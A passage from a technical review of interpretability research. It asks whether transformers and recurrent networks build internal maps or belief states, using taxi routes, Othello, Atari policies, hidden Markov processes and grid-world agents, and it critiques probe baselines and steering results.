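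The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. A continuation separates the states if it is valid from one but not the other, as S-E does for A and B. Recall is the share of separating continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Among all the continuations that the model accepts after only one of the histories, precision is the share that truly separate the states.

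| Training routes | Top turn is legal | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two shortest-path models score low partly because their training data shows which turns a sensible driver takes. Even a model that predicted these routes well would give a legal but roundabout turn a probability much lower than 1 per cent, which the test counts as rejecting the turn. With noisy paths, the route so far also carries information about the traffic, so even a perfect predictor might continue differently after two routes that reach the same intersection.

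Neither explanation accounts for the random-walk model's failures. In a random walk, the next turn depends only on the current junction, the destination and the number of turns so far. The compression test holds all three equal, so a perfect predictor would always pass, but this model failed for half of the states. If the probe is as accurate on these histories as on others, it returns the same junction for both histories in nearly all the failed pairs, so something other than the decoded junction must affect which turns the model allows.

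The severity of the failure depends on the threshold. At 0.01 per cent, the random-walk model scores 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall. At one in a million, compression rises to 0.99 but recall drops to 0.11, because the model now accepts too much. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the map is incoherent at every threshold. This is true in the sense that no threshold gives a perfect result, but the scores at 0.01 per cent indicate a much better map than the headline figure of 0.50 does.

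A transformer can pass these tests. Othello-GPT scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on precision and 1.00 on recall when trained on random games, but 0.00 on compression when trained on championship games. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough clues to fix the seating, but scored only 0.21 on compression. These language models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

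### The reconstructed map and detours

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each model's routes. They generated a route for each of 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination. Their algorithm places every junction at its true position and follows each route along real streets for as long as possible. When the route takes a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm adds a street in that direction and ends it at the nearby junction that lets the route continue longest. The map for the random-walk model included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others.

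Even if a model had the right map, occasional errors in its routes could put false streets in the map reconstructed from them. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and mislabelled a turn in about 20 per cent of them, the share that the random-walk model got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. This control is somewhat lenient because a correct route with one wrong label continues from the right junction, so adding a single false street to the map accounts for the error. After a model outputs an illegal turn, it has no correct junction to continue from.

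Vafa and colleagues used detours to test the model's map while it was navigating. As the model produced a route, each turn had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random legal one. The table gives the share of routes that stayed legal all the way to the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
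| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

Shortest-path routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two-thirds of them have no detour. About two-thirds of the routes stayed legal, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make the model fail. But the model was trained only on shortest-path routes, so the failures may be due as much to unfamiliar input as to an inaccurate internal map.

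The random-walk model could hardly have handled so many detours without a fairly accurate record of the taxi's location. The model trained on noisy shortest paths had the same 1.5 billion parameters, so size does not explain the random-walk model's advantage. The random-walk model did have three times as many training routes, which may have helped.

### Learning new tasks from the supposed states

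A model that represents the world in terms of certain states should also learn new tasks in terms of them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to test inductive bias, which is how a model generalises from little data. They mainly tested a model of planetary orbits, but also models trained on Othello games and on the moves of an agent that goes left, right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. They did not apply the test to the taxi models.

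For Othello and the line, the researchers gave every state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled examples and recorded its predictions for other histories. They repeated this with 100 different labellings. A model that generalises by state should give histories that lead to the same state the same prediction each time, and should often give different predictions to histories that lead to different states. They scored each tendency from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). The scores depend only on which histories share a state, so they are the same whether the investigator calls an Othello disc "black" or "mine".

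On the line with five positions, training to predict moves raised the transformer's same-state score from 0.27 to 0.48 but lowered its different-state score from 0.74 to 0.68. On Othello, the same-state score hardly changed, from 0.71 to 0.70, and the different-state score fell from 0.84 to 0.62, even though 99.9 per cent of the model's top moves were legal.

The transformer was more likely to give two different boards the same prediction when they allowed the same legal moves. The different-state score was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for other pairs of different boards. The model also tended to group the three middle positions on the line, which all allow the same moves. Both errors are the same kind as the confusion between junctions A and B.

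Vafa and colleagues (2025) also report that models with better scores do better on real tasks about the board, such as judging which player has more discs, but their figures show the opposite. They give the correlations without a sign, and their published scores reproduce the values for accuracy only as negative correlations, such as −0.96 for a question about the edge squares. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained recurrent network with extreme scores. Training on Othello moves also raised the transformer's accuracy at judging who had more discs from 75 to 96 per cent, although neither of its inductive-bias scores improved. The transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that the test does not detect.

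The result for planetary orbits is harder to dismiss. A transformer predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). After the model was fine-tuned to predict gravitational force, its predictions fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas was Newton's law. A simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the law every time.

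### Finding the states first and naming them later

All these tests start with states that a person supplied. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) instead derives states from recurrent networks that play Atari games. A recurrent network processes one input at a time and stores whatever it retains from earlier inputs in a single memory vector. The method turns such a network into a finite-state machine in five steps.

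1. Run the trained network and record two vectors at each step, the memory and the features computed from the screen.
2. For each kind of vector, train a small network with an encoder E, which compresses the vector x into a short code, and a decoder D, which reconstructs it. Rounding forces every entry of the code to be −1, 0 or 1, so the output is D(round(E(x))). This is a quantised bottleneck.
3. Insert both bottlenecks into the original network, so that the memory and the features pass through their codes at every step. If the network now plays worse, train it further to match its original action probabilities.
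4. Run the new network and list the codes that occur. Each memory code becomes a state with an action attached, each feature code becomes an input symbol, and a table of the observed transitions completes the machine.
5. Minimise the machine by merging states that lead to the same actions under every sequence of input symbols.

The last step applies the Myhill-Nerode criterion to actions instead of permitted turns. In Pong, a memory code with 64 entries could take about 10³⁰ values, but only 380 occurred. Minimisation reduced these to four states, and the machine still achieved the maximum score of 21. In Breakout, minimisation reduced 1,898 states to eight, but the bottlenecks had already cut the score from 773 to 423, so the small machine describes a weaker player than the original network. On synthetic tasks where the smallest machine was known, the method usually recovered it.

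In the minimal machine for Pong, each input symbol led to the same next state, whatever the previous state. Koul and colleagues concluded that the network played without using its memory.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021), Danesh, Koul and colleagues found such machines hard to interpret because frames from quite different moments of a game led to the same state. Minimisation preserves only actions. For example, a network might drive a taxi up and down whichever side of the block it is on, with separate memory codes for A, B, C and D. A and B always produce S, and C and D always produce N, so minimisation leaves two states. The machine no longer distinguishes west from east, although the network's memory codes did.

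Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the full machine and collapsed only the stretches in which each state had only one possible next state. For Pong, this left a single branching point, which the machine reached once per round. The branch it took depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Removing all but one of the branches did not lower the score. The same pruning worked for all seven Atari games studied and left a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen.

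One analysis suggested that Pong needed no memory, and the other that it needed no observations. Both can be true because the game was deterministic, so either the current frame or the elapsed time is enough to choose a good action. An investigator could name a state "ball approaching" or "step 40", and the game score would not favor either name. Lunar Lander involves chance, and pruning left 184 of 195 branching points in one machine, so observations clearly mattered there. Finding the states before naming them keeps the investigator's labels out of the fitting, but it does not determine what the states should be called.

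### Whether a coarse or partial map is still a map

Saying that the taxi models have no map may be too strict, since a map can leave out detail and still be useful. Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) give evidence in *Representing Formal Languages* that networks learn such maps. They trained recurrent networks on about 500 artificial languages and tried to decode the states of the smallest machine that recognizes each language. Linear probes confused certain states, and non-linear probes did no better. Merging a few of the confused states gave high accuracy, and the merged states were often clearly similar, such as matching the same pattern at different points in a string. Any merging makes decoding easier, but random merges helped less.

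They also measured whether the decoded states followed one another correctly, as in a transition test. A coarse map is useful only if it has this property. On the city block, merging A with B and C with D gives "north" and "south", and every move has one outcome: S leads to "south", N leads to "north", and E and W stay within "south". If only A and B are merged, S leads from "north" to either C or D, and the map does not determine which.

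A model that merged neighbouring junctions into districts would score high on compression and low on distinction. It would allow the same continuations after any two histories that ended at the same junction, but it would also confuse junctions within a district. The random-walk model has the opposite pattern, so it splits places instead of merging them. The other two models do badly on both tests, so coarseness can explain at most part of their failure.

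Splitting one state into several can be harmless. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Two states are enough, but a network trained on strings of up to ten symbols developed many more. The extra states were exact duplicates in their effects, and the network could handle strings of 10,000 symbols. Such duplicates would pass the compression test, whereas the random-walk model's versions of a junction differ in which turns they allow.

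Van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of states in the hidden layer of a one-layer transformer. One possible reason is that a transformer can access the whole sequence at every step, so it has less need to map different histories to the same activation.

The shortest-path models more plausibly have a partial map. Li and colleagues allow for a "local" world model, which holds only in some states of the world, and these models may have one for taxis on sensible routes. The compression test can't rule this out, because it uses only histories from random walks in which the model gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent. A fairer test would compare histories that are shortest paths.

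For the random-walk model, the results rule out only the claim that the junction is a "causally complete" world model, which Li and colleagues define as one that determines the network's output by itself. The junction does not determine the output even when combined with the destination and the number of turns. It could still strongly influence the next turn, and the model's success with detours suggests that some record of location does. Vafa and colleagues never edited the activations, so it is unknown whether their probe reads that same record.

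## Probabilities over hidden states in transformers trained on a known process

The tests on the taxi models compared which turns were possible after different routes. An investigator who knows the random process behind the training data can also calculate, before looking inside the network, how likely each continuation is and what a perfect predictor would have to keep track of. The result can serve as the target of a bridge function. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) fitted a map from the activations of small transformers to such a target.

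### Two updates by hand

A hidden Markov model moves at random among a set of states and outputs a symbol with each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. In a small example that Shai and colleagues call Z1R, the output is a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, in a repeating cycle.

| Current state | Symbol | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | 0 | S₁ |
| S₁ | 1 | Sᵣ |
| Sᵣ | 0 or 1, equally likely | S₀ |

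The observer's belief b is a list of three probabilities, one per state. For each symbol x, the matrix T(x) gives the probability of outputting x and moving from the row's state to the column's state. After seeing x, the observer updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′ = bT(x) / (bT(x)**1**)

The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and the new probabilities add up to one.

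Before the observer sees any symbols, each state has probability 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The machine may have been in S₁, which always outputs 1 and moves to Sᵣ, or in Sᵣ, which outputs 1 half the time and moves to S₀. So bT(1) = (1/6, 0, 1/3), and dividing by the sum, 1/2, gives b′ = (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the second symbol is also 1, the machine can't have been in S₀, which only outputs 0. Now bT(1) = (1/3, 0, 0) and the new belief is (1, 0, 0), so the observer knows for certain that the machine is in S₀.

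"Belief" here means the probabilities an ideal observer would assign, which is narrower than the attitude Chalmers discusses. Belief in this sense depends little on the choice of hidden states. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state without mentioning hidden states, as any summary of the history that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does. Many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, but for processes like these, the beliefs from any two of the smallest such models are linear recombinations of each other. A linear probe therefore can't tell them apart, just as it can't distinguish the two descriptions of an Othello square.

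### A fractal inside a triangle

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three states, each paired with one of the symbols A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then outputs the resulting state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

A belief about three states is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents complete ignorance. Each update first allows for a possible change of state, which pulls each probability b towards 1/3 (b becomes 0.85b + 0.05). It then multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the observed letter in that state and rescales the results to sum to 1. Starting from the centre, an A leads to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A leads to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013),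 while a B leads to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

The update for A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller one near A's corner, and the updates for B and C do the same near theirs. After any letter, the matching state has a probability of at least 0.37, which leaves a hole around the centre. The updates for the next letter squeeze a copy of the whole pattern, including the hole, into each smaller triangle. Repeating this indefinitely produces a fractal, a shape that contains smaller, slightly warped copies of itself.

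### The 2024 fit

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64 numbers per activation to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences. They then ran it on every sequence of up to ten symbols, labelled each activation a with the ideal belief, and found the matrix W and constants c that minimised the squared error of

b ≈ Wa + c

An affine map (a linear map plus a constant) of the final layer's activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

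Fitting the map on only 20 per cent of the sequences and testing it on the rest gave about as good a fit. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences made the map send every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal sharpened gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the experiment with 16 networks trained ten times as long, and both the predictions and the fit kept improving smoothly. In one network trained a hundred times as long, the fit eventually worsened slightly and then levelled off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't compute the exact beliefs and may settle on an approximation.

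The 2024 result is now best read as a starting point, because later studies have changed how the fit can be interpreted. Shai and colleagues themselves noted that they had found the beliefs but had not tested whether the network updates them.

### Beliefs that predict the same next symbol

Mess3 has a weakness as a test, because the belief over hidden states can be calculated from a perfect predictor's output. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659 times the probability of A's state, and the same formula applies to B and C. The representation is therefore not emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

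A better test needs different beliefs that lead to the same prediction. Z1R has three of them:

| Symbols so far | Belief (S₀, S₁, Sᵣ) | Next is 0 | Next two: 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three give even odds for the next symbol but different odds for the next two. A network that discarded the difference would make worse predictions one step later.

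Shai and colleagues used a process that outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An ideal observer moves among 36 beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. The researchers decoded these beliefs from the network's activations and measured the distance between each pair. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the decoded distances, while differences in next-symbol probabilities accounted for only 31 per cent. This is the study's strongest result, because it could not have been obtained from the network's current prediction alone.

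However, the 36 beliefs appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. The theory requires the information to be somewhere in the network, but it does not specify a layer or require a linear format. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Goldstein built by hand, which solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that a theory of ideal prediction also leaves open how a network will generalise to sequences held out of training.

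### Whether a linear map could find the shape by chance

A linear map from 64 dimensions to a flat triangle has a lot of freedom, but not enough to reproduce the fractal from random labels. When n examples are labelled at random, a linear map with p inputs explains, on average, p/(n − 1) of the variance in the labels. There are 88,572 Mess3 sequences of one to ten symbols, so this share is 64/88,571, or less than 0.1%. The map can therefore do little better than predict the average label, which is why the shuffled fit collapsed to the centre.

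The risk is greater for the process with 36 beliefs. The joined layers have 256 numbers and the process has fewer than 1,300 possible sequences, so random labels would give a share of about 0.2. Shai and colleagues describe the shuffle test only for Mess3. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies it to pretrained language models with the same probe settings for real and shuffled labels, which is the right comparison.

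Shuffling does not rule out that the network merely preserves its input, since the ideal belief depends mostly on recent symbols. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) fitted probes to two-layer transformers trained on a four-state process. On the version with the clearest symbols, the probe explained 92.5 per cent of the variance in the ideal beliefs. Its error, measured as the divergence between the decoded and true probabilities, was 0.029, compared with 0.032 for a probe on an untrained transformer and 0.027 for a probe that saw only the last four symbols.

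X stopped training its networks as soon as their predictions were close to ideal, so the networks may have lacked the finer distinctions that develop later. In the Mess3 network, the fit improved with training, and the structure of an untrained network can't explain that improvement. But Shai and colleagues did not report how much of the fractal a probe could reconstruct from the last few symbols alone, so the baseline for their fit is unknown.

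### Directions that decode but do not steer

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the directions found by the affine fit affect the original Mess3 network's output. They edited the final activation to move the decoded belief across the triangle, then compared the network's new predictions with those the new belief implies.

| Method | Decoding error | Steering error |
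|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, as in 2024 | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary fit decoded beliefs about forty times more accurately than ridge regression, but steering with it had almost no effect. Ridge regression is the same fit with a penalty λ on large weights. Along any one of the main axes of variation in the activations, the weight it assigns is

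w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation and the belief along that axis, σ² is the activation's variance there, and n is the number of examples. Suppose one axis has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. With λ = 0, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mostly on the axis that hardly varies. A tiny edit along that axis is then enough to change the decoded belief completely, and the network barely responds. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.1.

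Testing on held-out sequences did not expose the problem, because the ordinary fit still decoded them about ten times more accurately than ridge regression. The two methods that did steer the network produced a visibly distorted triangle. The 2024 fractal therefore looks crisp partly because of faint traces in the activations that have little effect on the output. Deriving the target from theory prevents the investigator from choosing convenient labels, but the fitted directions can still be wrong.

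The success of the other two methods also shows only that the edited directions control the prediction, not that the network uses one belief to compute the next. Emneby and colleagues edited the activation just before the output, and in Mess3 the output and the belief carry the same information.

### How attention builds the triangle

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention combines information from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention step could do instead and compared this with one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. Their formula for the probabilities of the hidden state S is

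r = P(S) + Σₙ [P(S | symbol n steps back) − P(S)]

It starts from the probabilities given no evidence and adds a separate correction for each symbol, calculated as if that symbol were the only one observed. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step. For x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, and the attention weights in the trained network fell off at the same rate.

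The sum differs from the Bayesian belief. If each state outputs its own letter 60 per cent of the time, a long run of As brings the sum for A's state to 0.93, while Bayes' rule gives 0.82. The sum counts every A in full, even though another A is to be expected after several of them. Just after the attention step, the activations formed a fractal close to the one the formula predicts and unlike the Bayesian one. The rest of the layer, which processes each position separately, then reshaped it into the Bayesian one.

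The formula also predicted that a network with one attention head would fail when x is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so a symbol's influence should change sign at each step, but attention weights can't be negative. A network with one head did represent the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions, while a network with a second head that acted in the opposite direction matched the theory. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because a flexible probe would not produce a failure at the predicted value of x. The predicted and observed shapes agreed best when states output their own letter 20 to 60 per cent of the time, a range that excludes the 85 per cent used in 2024.

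### Steering along a curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, looked for similar structure in a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They gave it lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

They then used nine means from 300 to 700, kept the standard deviation at 100, and averaged the activations for each mean. The averages lay on a smooth curve, which they call a belief manifold. Varying the standard deviation produced a second curve. Linear probes distinguished the nine means with 87 per cent accuracy at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. But a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only on means close to those two, so no single direction represents "a higher mean" throughout the range.

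This matters for interventions. The usual way to steer the model from a mean of 300 to one of 500 is to go halfway along the straight line between the average activations for 300 and 700:

h′ = h + 0.5(m₇₀₀ − m₃₀₀)

The model's predicted mean moved as intended, but the predicted standard deviation rose far above 100 because the line leaves the curve where the model's normal activations lie. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activation along the curve instead, the mean changed and the standard deviation stayed close to 100. Steering with probe directions that turned gradually along the range had a similar advantage, but only for means between 300 and 500.

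An independent researcher later reproduced the curves and the advantage of steering along them. The original study also reported a smaller finding, that the probe directions spanned more dimensions at each successive layer and then fewer at the last. The drop at the last layer disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different algorithm, so it was at least partly a property of the probes.

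Sarfati and colleagues also switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. An ideal observer who assumed a single fixed distribution would average all the numbers, and 300 numbers after the switch would still expect a mean of about 392. Llama's predicted mean moved to 700 much faster. An observer who expected occasional switches would also have moved quickly, so this result doesn't show that Llama is a poor Bayesian. There is one correct belief after each Mess3 sequence because the process is known, but with a pretrained model the investigator has to guess what assumptions about the process the model learned in training.

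### When nobody knows the process

Shai and colleagues point out that any body of text can be described as the output of some hidden Markov model, if the model may have infinitely many states. The argument therefore applies in principle to ordinary language, but nobody can write down the states or calculate the beliefs, so it gives no target to compare with the activations. Even for board games, a belief would need more dimensions than an activation has, so a network could store it only in compressed form.

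A known process can also be planted in ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write documents while nudging its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear probe on the transformer's activations explained 49 per cent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. It correctly identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer.

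A control network was trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it learned the eight directions but not the ring. A probe on it still explained 41 per cent of the variance and identified the direction 52 per cent of the time. The main network's accuracy is higher than the control's by about a quarter of the gap between the control and the ideal observer. Most of its raw score comes from recognising the current direction, and a smaller part from information about which directions can follow.

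Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each of the eight directions and found the averages arranged in a ring, in the right order. This was misleading, because activations carry traces of the previous direction, which was always a neighbour, and this alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only the text before the first change in each document, the obvious ring disappeared. A search for a circle in the right order still found one that explained 38 per cent of the variance among the averages. That is weak evidence by itself, since the average over all 2,520 possible orders is 2/7, or 29 per cent, whatever the activations are. But the true order scored highest of them all, while in the control networks it ranked near the middle.

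*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for belief triangles in Gemma-2-9B, which had not been deliberately trained to contain them. The method groups related features from a sparse autoencoder and fits a triangle, or a similar shape with more corners, to each group. Such a shape can arise without any belief if each feature covers its own part of it, so Levinson tested whether position within the shape predicted the model's next token better than the best single feature did. Five of 13 promising groups passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of three groups of randomly chosen features passed.

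Three random groups are too few to make this contrast convincing. If the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 groups, all three random groups would still have failed 29 per cent of the time. Steering scores did not separate the random groups from the others either, ranging from 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups and from 0.12 to 0.42 for the rest. The group with the highest steering score also passed the prediction test. It seems to involve grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third. A language model named the corners after the shape had been found, and there is no calculated belief to compare them with.

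## Where a language-model agent takes itself to be in a grid world

An agent's moves are evidence about where it takes itself to be. Two 2026 studies therefore compared gpt-oss-20b's moves through grids drawn in text with information decoded from the model. In February, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map of the whole grid from the model's activations. In October, Okcu and colleagues decoded a probability for every state the agent could be in.

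At each step the prompt shows the full grid, with one symbol per cell and an "A" for the agent. The model writes some reasoning and then outputs up, down, left or right.

### A map decoded one cell at a time

The probe that Arghal and colleagues trained takes an activation h and the coordinates of a queried cell, and returns one of five labels:

g(h, x, y) = agent, goal, wall, open or padding

Padding smaller grids to 15 × 15 lets one probe handle every size. Querying each cell in turn produces a map. The main results use activations from layer 15 at the last three tokens before the model starts to reason.

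On 11 × 11 grids, a two-layer probe labelled 75.7 per cent of cells correctly and a linear probe 39.1 per cent. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes its surroundings non-linearly. That doesn't follow, because a linear probe of this form could not locate the agent even in a perfectly linear encoding. Its score for "agent" is

w·h + ux + vy + k

Moving the query from one cell to another changes this score by the same amount whatever the activation is, so the probe can't track the agent's position. Suppose the activation held the agent's coordinates as two numbers, a and b. The probe would have to check whether x = a and y = b, for example by computing −(x − a)² − (y − b)², which contains the products xa and yb. Colour in Othello raised the same difficulty.

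A fairer linear test would predict the agent's cell from the activation alone. The study includes such a test for the distance to the goal, which involves no queried cell. In that test, the linear probe (R² = 0.42) did about as well as the non-linear one (R² = 0.40) before reasoning.

The 75.7 per cent figure also needs a baseline for comparison. If the outer ring of the grid is always wall, as in the prompt's example, a probe can label 40 of the 121 cells from their coordinates and the size of the grid.

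The decoded maps are blurred. Depending on grid size, the probe finds 72 to 100 per cent of agent cells and 83 to 99 per cent of goal cells, but it also gives those labels to several nearby cells. Part of this blur comes from how the probe was trained. Each grid has only one agent cell, so the researchers repeated examples of the rare labels until all labels were equally common. For example, if the activation narrows the agent's position to five equally likely cells, the odds of "agent" against "open" are 1 to 4 for each cell. If open cells were originally 60 times as common as agent cells, the repetition multiplies those odds by 60, making them 15 to 1, so the probe labels all five cells "agent".

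Taking only the most probable cell on each map avoids this problem. That cell was on average less than two steps from the true cell, even on 15 × 15 grids, although it matched the true cell less often as the grids grew.

The accuracy of the map dropped from 75 per cent before the model reasoned to 60 per cent after, while a separate decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. By the end of its written reasoning, the model has usually settled on a move, so a map is less useful at the last tokens.

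### Mistakes that make sense on the decoded map

If the agent is acting on a mistaken belief about its position, its mistakes should be good moves from the position it believes it is in. To test this, Arghal and colleagues computed the shortest routes on both the true grid and the decoded map. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate internal maps account for a substantial share of the agent's failures.

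This result should be judged against how often a wrong map would favour the agent's move by chance. The agent has four possible moves, so if a map is unrelated to its choice, the chance that the map favours the chosen move is the number of optimal moves on the map divided by four. That is 25 per cent with one optimal move and 50 per cent with two, as on an open grid whenever the goal is in a different row and column from the agent. If the map has a single best move that always differs from the true one, the chance rises to a third, because the agent's mistake is one of the three remaining moves.

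A decoded map is usually close to the truth, though, so the right comparison is a map with errors of the same size in random directions. Suppose the goal is straight above the agent, and the agent wrongly steps right. If a map places the goal one column to the left, in the correct column or one column to the right with equal probability, the step will look correct on the map a third of the time, even though the map contains no information about the agent. The actual rate depends on the walls and on how far off the maps are, so someone would have to measure it, for instance by shuffling the decoding errors between steps. Arghal and colleagues don't report this baseline in the main text or the appendices.

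The 57.9 per cent figure is an average over five grid sizes, and it varies widely with wall density. It is 88.4 per cent at the lowest wall density where the agent makes any mistakes, and 37.4 per cent in mazes with a single route to the goal. The chance rate probably also falls as walls are added, since open grids often have two optimal moves and these mazes have one. The agent also errs most in the mazes, on a third of its moves.

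The appendix also reports what share of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the true grid. This allows a more direct test because, combined with the other figures, it gives the share of all moves that only one of the two maps can explain.

| Per cent | 7 × 7 | 15 × 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal on the true grid | 97.3 | 78.7 |
| Optimal on the decoded map | 90.1 | 78.5 |
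| Truly suboptimal moves that the decoded map explains | 48.3 | 60.1 |
| Moves suboptimal on the decoded map that the true grid explains | 86.6 | 61.1 |
| All moves: optimal on the decoded map only | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| All moves: optimal on the true grid only | 8.6 | 13.1 |

If the decoded map were the agent's belief, then where it disagrees with the true grid printed in the prompt, the agent's moves should fit the decoded map better. On the smallest grids, the moves fit the true grid more than six times as often as the decoded map, and on the largest, they fit the two about equally often. Errors in the probe could be hiding an internal map that predicts the moves better, but the test gives no evidence of one.

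Arghal and colleagues suspect that choosing a single cell each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed the three, five or ten most probable cells for each, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. But if a move only has to suit one candidate, a larger set automatically explains more moves. In the example with the goal straight above, including the columns on either side makes left, right and up all optimal.

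### One belief over 142 states

Okcu and colleagues used a single 9 × 9 grid in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door before it can reach the goal. A state s consists of the agent's cell, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. The grid's 39 walkable cells give 156 combinations, of which 142 can occur.

They trained one probe for each part of the state, a non-linear one for the cell and linear ones for the key and the door. The belief multiplies the three outputs,

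q(s) ∝ q(cell) · q(key) · q(door)

and rescales the results so that the 142 probabilities sum to one. If the probes give 0.6 to a cell, 0.9 to holding the key and 0.8 to a closed door, that state gets 0.432 before rescaling. Multiplying treats the three parts as independent apart from the impossible combinations. The formula therefore can't represent a belief such as "either at the door with the key or back at the start without it".

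The probes' accuracy on states left out of training was as follows.

| Per cent correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact cell | 34.8 | 13.1 |
| Within one cell | 95.5 | 60.8 |
| Holding the key | 100.0 | 89.5 |
| Door open | 100.0 | 88.6 |

A random guess would hit the exact cell 2.6 per cent of the time and land within one cell at most 13 per cent of the time, since a cell and its neighbours make up no more than five of the 39 cells. The activations thus clearly contain the rough position, and it becomes harder to read after reasoning, as in the earlier study.

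The low exact score is weaker evidence than it appears that the model represents its position vaguely. The layout never changes and the prompt leaves out earlier moves, so a given state always produces the same prompt and activations before reasoning. The 762 held-out steps therefore contain only about 28 different inputs, and the training steps about 114. With 8,640 numbers per input, a probe can memorize the training states.

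The study's counts suggest that the cell probe memorised its training states. All three probes were right both before and after reasoning on 2,465 of the 3,194 steps. At most 100 of those were held-out steps, because the cell probe was right on only 13.1 per cent of held-out steps after reasoning. The rest must come from the 2,432 training steps, so all three probes were right on at least 97 per cent of those. A probe that has memorised its training states will tend to output a neighbouring state from the training set when given an unfamiliar one, and this alone would produce many near misses and few exact hits.

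### The belief-action gap

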